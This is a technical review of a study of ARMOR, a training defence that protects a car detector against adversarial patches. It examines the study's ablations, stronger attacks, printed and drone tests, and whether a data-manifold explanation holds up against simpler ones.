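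The test images also come from the same feed as the training images and show the same road from the same angle. That is realistic for a fixed camera, but the results don't show how the detector would perform in another season or on another street. The labels may also make the test easier. Du and colleagues made their labels by running their detector at a threshold of 0.5 and deleting the false boxes by hand. If Wang and colleagues kept those labels, the test leaves out every car that the original detector missed on the clean images.

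### What each part adds

Wang and colleagues trained six versions of the detector to measure the effect of each part. The "masked phase" uses only masked images, and the "mixed phase" uses both masked and raw images.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer | Confidence, defence-aware | AP, clean | AP, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
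| + weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| + weather, random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| + weather, random patches, masked phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| + weather, random patches, mixed phase | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All parts (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Weather effects doubled the mean confidence under the transfer patch but barely raised it under the defence-aware patch. Random patches raised it under the defence-aware patch from 0.14 to 0.25. The masked phase then raised it to 0.59, the largest gain in the table, but AP under the same attack fell from 0.92 to 0.30.

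AP fell because the detector began to report cars that weren't there. In a masked image, everything visible belongs to a labelled car, so the detector can lower its training loss by reporting a car wherever the image isn't black, without learning what a car looks like. On a raw frame, where the background is visible, that rule produces false boxes all over the street.

An attack makes these false boxes more damaging. Suppose a frame contains one car with a score of 0.8 and a piece of road with a score of 0.7. The car ranks first, so AP is 1. If a patch lowers the car's score to 0.6, the road ranks first. Any threshold low enough to include the car then also includes the road, so half of the boxes are wrong and AP is 0.5.

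The mixed phase corrects this by showing the detector roads and buildings that have no boxes, so reporting a car wherever something is visible increases the loss. AP under the defence-aware attack recovered to 0.97, and mean confidence rose slightly to 0.62.

The masked phase's mean of 0.59 could partly reflect a detector that gives high scores to anything visible, including a car with a patch. But the final detector gives the cars 0.62 and nearly always ranks them above everything else, so indiscriminate scoring can't be the main reason for the improvement.

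ARMOR's black backgrounds may make the false boxes worse. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes training on videos with masked backgrounds, using a different random colour for each video, because one fixed colour might not help the network learn useful features. With random colours, the detector could no longer identify a car as anything that isn't black, although it could still identify one as anything that isn't a single flat colour.

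The masked phase helps against an attacker who has the defended detector, but an operator who worries mainly about transfer attacks may not need it. The version that went straight to the mixed phase had a mean of 0.78 under the transfer patch, compared with 0.73 for the full method, and was also slightly more confident on clean images.

The table has no row for masking without random patches, so it doesn't show whether masking works by itself. It also has no row for extra phases of training on raw images, so some of the benefit credited to masking may come from more training.

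### Stronger attacks on ARMOR

One weakness of the defence-aware patch in the main test was that its optimisation started from the transfer patch instead of random colours. Wang and colleagues tried five changes to the attack and measured ARMOR's mean confidence after each.

| Change to the attack | ARMOR's mean confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Different optimiser (SGD instead of Adam) | 0.66 |
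| Optimised on raw images instead of the mixed set | 0.57 |
| Lowers the final probability instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Lowers the mean score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
| Starts from random colours | 0.48 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the last result that weaknesses of the original detector don't carry over easily to ARMOR. This is plausible, since a patch made for the original detector was a poor starting point for attacking ARMOR. But it also means that 0.62 is too optimistic a measure of ARMOR's resistance to an informed attacker.

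A mean score of 0.48 is below the usual threshold. If the scores are spread evenly around the mean, the detector misses slightly more than half of the cars. The true worst case may be lower still, because four of the five changes helped the attacker and each was tested separately. An attacker could start from random colours, use raw images and lower the mean score all at once.

ARMOR still did better under this attack than the other defences did under the original one, where their means were between 0.14 and 0.30. A stronger attack might lower their means too. There is good evidence that ARMOR makes a defence-aware attack harder, but not that it reliably keeps cars visible to the detector.

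### Printed sheets, a drone and toy cars

The remaining tests changed the camera, the detector or the conditions. The table gives mean confidence.

| Test | Patch | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sheet, side street | None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| | Transfer | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone | None | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Transfer | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| | Defence-aware | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Small detector, side street | None | 0.66 | 0.68 |
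| | Transfer | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | None | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| | Transfer | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The printed sheet is the most realistic test, and ARMOR's mean of 0.75 was about twice the fine-tuned detector's. The sheet was about as effective in print as on the computer, even though the print had a lower resolution and reflected light from the street. ARMOR's advantage therefore extends to printed patches.

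However, all the printed patches were transfer patches. The printed test also seems to lack clean footage of its own, since its clean scores exactly match those from the 63 digital test images. A blank or random sheet on the same roof would have shown how much of the remaining drop comes from covering the car.

Under the defence-aware patch, ARMOR also outperformed fine-tuning on the drone footage, where the background changed constantly as the camera moved, so it doesn't depend on a still scene. Its advantage was 0.28, compared with 0.48 on the side street, mainly because the fine-tuned detector resisted the attack much better in the car park.

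The gap between ARMOR and the fine-tuned detector also narrowed when Wang and colleagues added random snow, rain, fog and other effects to the side-street test images. ARMOR averaged 0.85 without a patch, 0.61 under the transfer patch and 0.54 under the defence-aware patch. The fine-tuned detector averaged about 0.35 under both patches. Its mean under the defence-aware patch was only 0.14 without the weather effects, so the weather seems to have disrupted the attack on it. This is a mild test of unfamiliar conditions, because all the detectors with fine-tuning had already trained on the same kinds of artificial weather.

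The small detector was YOLOv11n, which has about 3 million parameters, compared with more than 60 million for YOLOv3. Without fine-tuning, it hardly worked, with a mean of 0.12 on clean images. The patch had no effect on the ARMOR version, but this was an easy test because Wang and colleagues had optimised the patch against YOLOv3, and it lowered the fine-tuned version's mean by only 0.11.

ARMOR performed poorly in the blur test, even without an attack. Driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous, so Wang and colleagues filmed three palm-sized models with pull-back motors and tested them with detectors fine-tuned on the original side street. Without a patch, ARMOR's mean was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.92 for the undefended one. The standard deviation was 0.27, so ARMOR probably missed many of these cars.

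ARMOR did better when the blurred cars carried patches, with a mean confidence of 0.59 compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning. Judged by mean confidence alone, that gain would outweigh the loss on clean cars only if more than about 45 per cent of the blurred cars carried a patch, and on an ordinary street almost none would. An operator who expects blurred cars would need to add blurred images to the training set and check that the clean scores recover.

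### Does the manifold explain the improvement?

Wang and colleagues argue that ARMOR works because the detector learns features confined to the data manifold. To test this, they took features from a late layer of both ARMOR and the undefended detector, reduced them to 30 dimensions with PCA, and made three measurements.

The first was intrinsic dimension, again estimated from nearest neighbours. If T_i is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

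d = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / T_i),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k − 1. For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a dimension of 0.96, close to a line, and neighbours at distances 1, 1.41 and 2 give 1.92, close to a surface.

The estimate was 1.64 ± 0.54 for ARMOR and 1.74 ± 0.57 for the undefended detector. Wang and colleagues interpret this 5.7 per cent reduction as a sign that ARMOR's features are more closely limited to the cars. But the difference of 0.10 is less than a fifth of the spread within either detector, so it is very weak evidence of an important difference between them.

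Even a clear difference could come from fine-tuning rather than from masking and random patches, because the undefended detector had never trained on the side street. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that the dimension of a network's last-layer features generally falls during normal training. The comparison needed here was with the plain fine-tuned detector, which trained on the same street without masking or random patches.

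The estimator is also open to doubt. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in almost all common networks. Yet estimates from the usual methods, including the one Wang and colleagues used, increase in the early layers. A change in the estimate therefore need not reflect a change in the true dimension. The proof concerns the layers of a single network, so it doesn't refute a comparison between two detectors.

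Research on other networks doesn't settle whether low dimension is associated with robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that more robust image classifiers had lower-dimensional "perceptual manifolds", which are roughly the sets of images that a classifier assigns to a class. This supports the association, but perceptual manifolds are different from the features of street images. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) measured features and found the opposite. The features had 12 dimensions in an ordinary classifier and 143 in an adversarially trained one.

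Fitting a flat surface to the features around each point gave an error of 0.37 ± 0.06 for ARMOR and 0.41 ± 0.14 for the undefended detector. ARMOR's features are more uniform by this measure, but again, ordinary fine-tuning on one street might have the same effect.

The last measurement was the cosine between the direction in which a patch moves the features and the local tangent space, where 1 means that the move lies entirely within the tangent space. The mean was 0.96 ± 0.04 for the undefended detector and 0.90 ± 0.24 for ARMOR. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches work through on-manifold directions in both detectors, but that no consistent direction is available in ARMOR.

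The larger spread may come from a few outliers rather than from directions that are scattered overall. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a mean of 0.90 with a spread of 0.24 requires some very low values. For example, if nine out of ten cases had a cosine of 0.98 and the tenth had 0.18, the mean and spread would match ARMOR's exactly. Most patches would then follow the tangent space as closely as before, and a few would follow it much less closely.

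The high means are also less striking if the tangent space has many dimensions. In 30 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.26 with a two-dimensional tangent space and about 0.82 with a 20-dimensional one. The cosines compare directions among compressed features, so they don't show that the patched photograph itself lies on the manifold of street images.

Wang and colleagues tested each detector with its own patch, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. An experiment by Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* illustrates the problem. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, most with one of three kinds of adversarial training. Of these three groups, the one that lost the least accuracy under its own attack also had the largest shifts in its internal features at the higher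 attack strengths.

This was partly because the attack was easier to resist. At the same nominal strength, it lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for one of the other attacks. Ismalej and colleagues therefore recommend testing every network on every attack and reporting accuracy and geometry together. For ARMOR, that would mean measuring how the same patches move the features of the undefended, fine-tuned and ARMOR detectors.

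### Simpler explanations

Masking could help just by making the detector rely less on the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained bird classifiers on photographs with masked backgrounds and tested them on unmasked ones, much as ARMOR does. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs with other scenes, masked training improved accuracy by 1.3 to 8.4 percentage points across six models. On the original photographs, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Masked training can therefore change how a model treats unmasked images, and explaining the change doesn't require a data manifold.

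Training a detector to rely less on the background also protects it against some patches. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, placed a patch in the corner of the image, where it didn't touch the objects it was meant to hide. The patch lowered YOLOv2's mean AP from 76.9 to 56.2. They then trained a detector with a penalty whenever pixels outside an object's box influenced that object's score. Mean AP under attack rose to 64.8, and clean performance hardly changed.

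A cruder method was to train the detector on images of objects pasted into unrelated scenes. This gave a mean AP of 60.4 under attack but lowered the mean AP on clean images to 65.7, so a detector can lose a lot of accuracy when it stops using the background.

ARMOR shows a similar benefit against patterns beside the car. With strips around the car, ARMOR's mean confidence was 0.78, while the other defences had means between 0.21 and 0.66. ARMOR's random patches were always on the cars, so masking is a more likely reason for this result than fine-tuning.

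It is harder to see why ignoring the background would help against a sheet on the roof, because the road around the car is still visible and could help the detector recognise it. Suppose half of a car's score comes from the car and half from its surroundings. If a roof patch cancels the car's half, a detector that uses the surroundings keeps the other half, while one that ignores them scores zero. Less reliance on context therefore can't be the whole explanation.

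Training on covered cars is another candidate, but by itself it gives little protection against a determined attacker. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained image classifiers on patches with random content and then attacked them with optimised ones. After 10 steps of optimisation, their error rate was 54.7 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. After 1,000 steps, it was 97.5 per cent, and the protection had almost disappeared.

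Rao and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each image, which is harder to defend against than one printed pattern for a whole scene. Their result is still consistent with the ARMOR ablation, in which random patches alone raised the defence-aware mean only to 0.25. Their result is also a reason to test ARMOR with longer attacks and more starting points.

The most convincing simple explanation involves both the masking and the random patches. If the background is black and a random patch covers the middle of the car, the detector can use only what is left, such as the bonnet, the boot and the outline, which a roof sheet also leaves visible. With random patches alone, the detector can make up for the hidden roof by using the road and other surroundings, but masking removes them. This would explain why adding the masked phase had such a large effect.

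It would also fit the poor results with motion blur, because blur changes the edges of a car. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that ARMOR fails there because it depends on what the cars looked like in training, and blur alters those features.

If this explanation is correct, masking without random patches should help much less against a roof sheet, and a pattern covering the whole car should defeat ARMOR more easily than a roof sheet does. A comparison with projection by a generative model would also be useful. Wang and colleagues left out on-manifold training because it needs too many images, and none of the defences they compared rebuilds the frame with a generative model. Their results therefore don't show whether masking is a good substitute for learning the manifold, or whether ARMOR would work just as well without the idea of a manifold.
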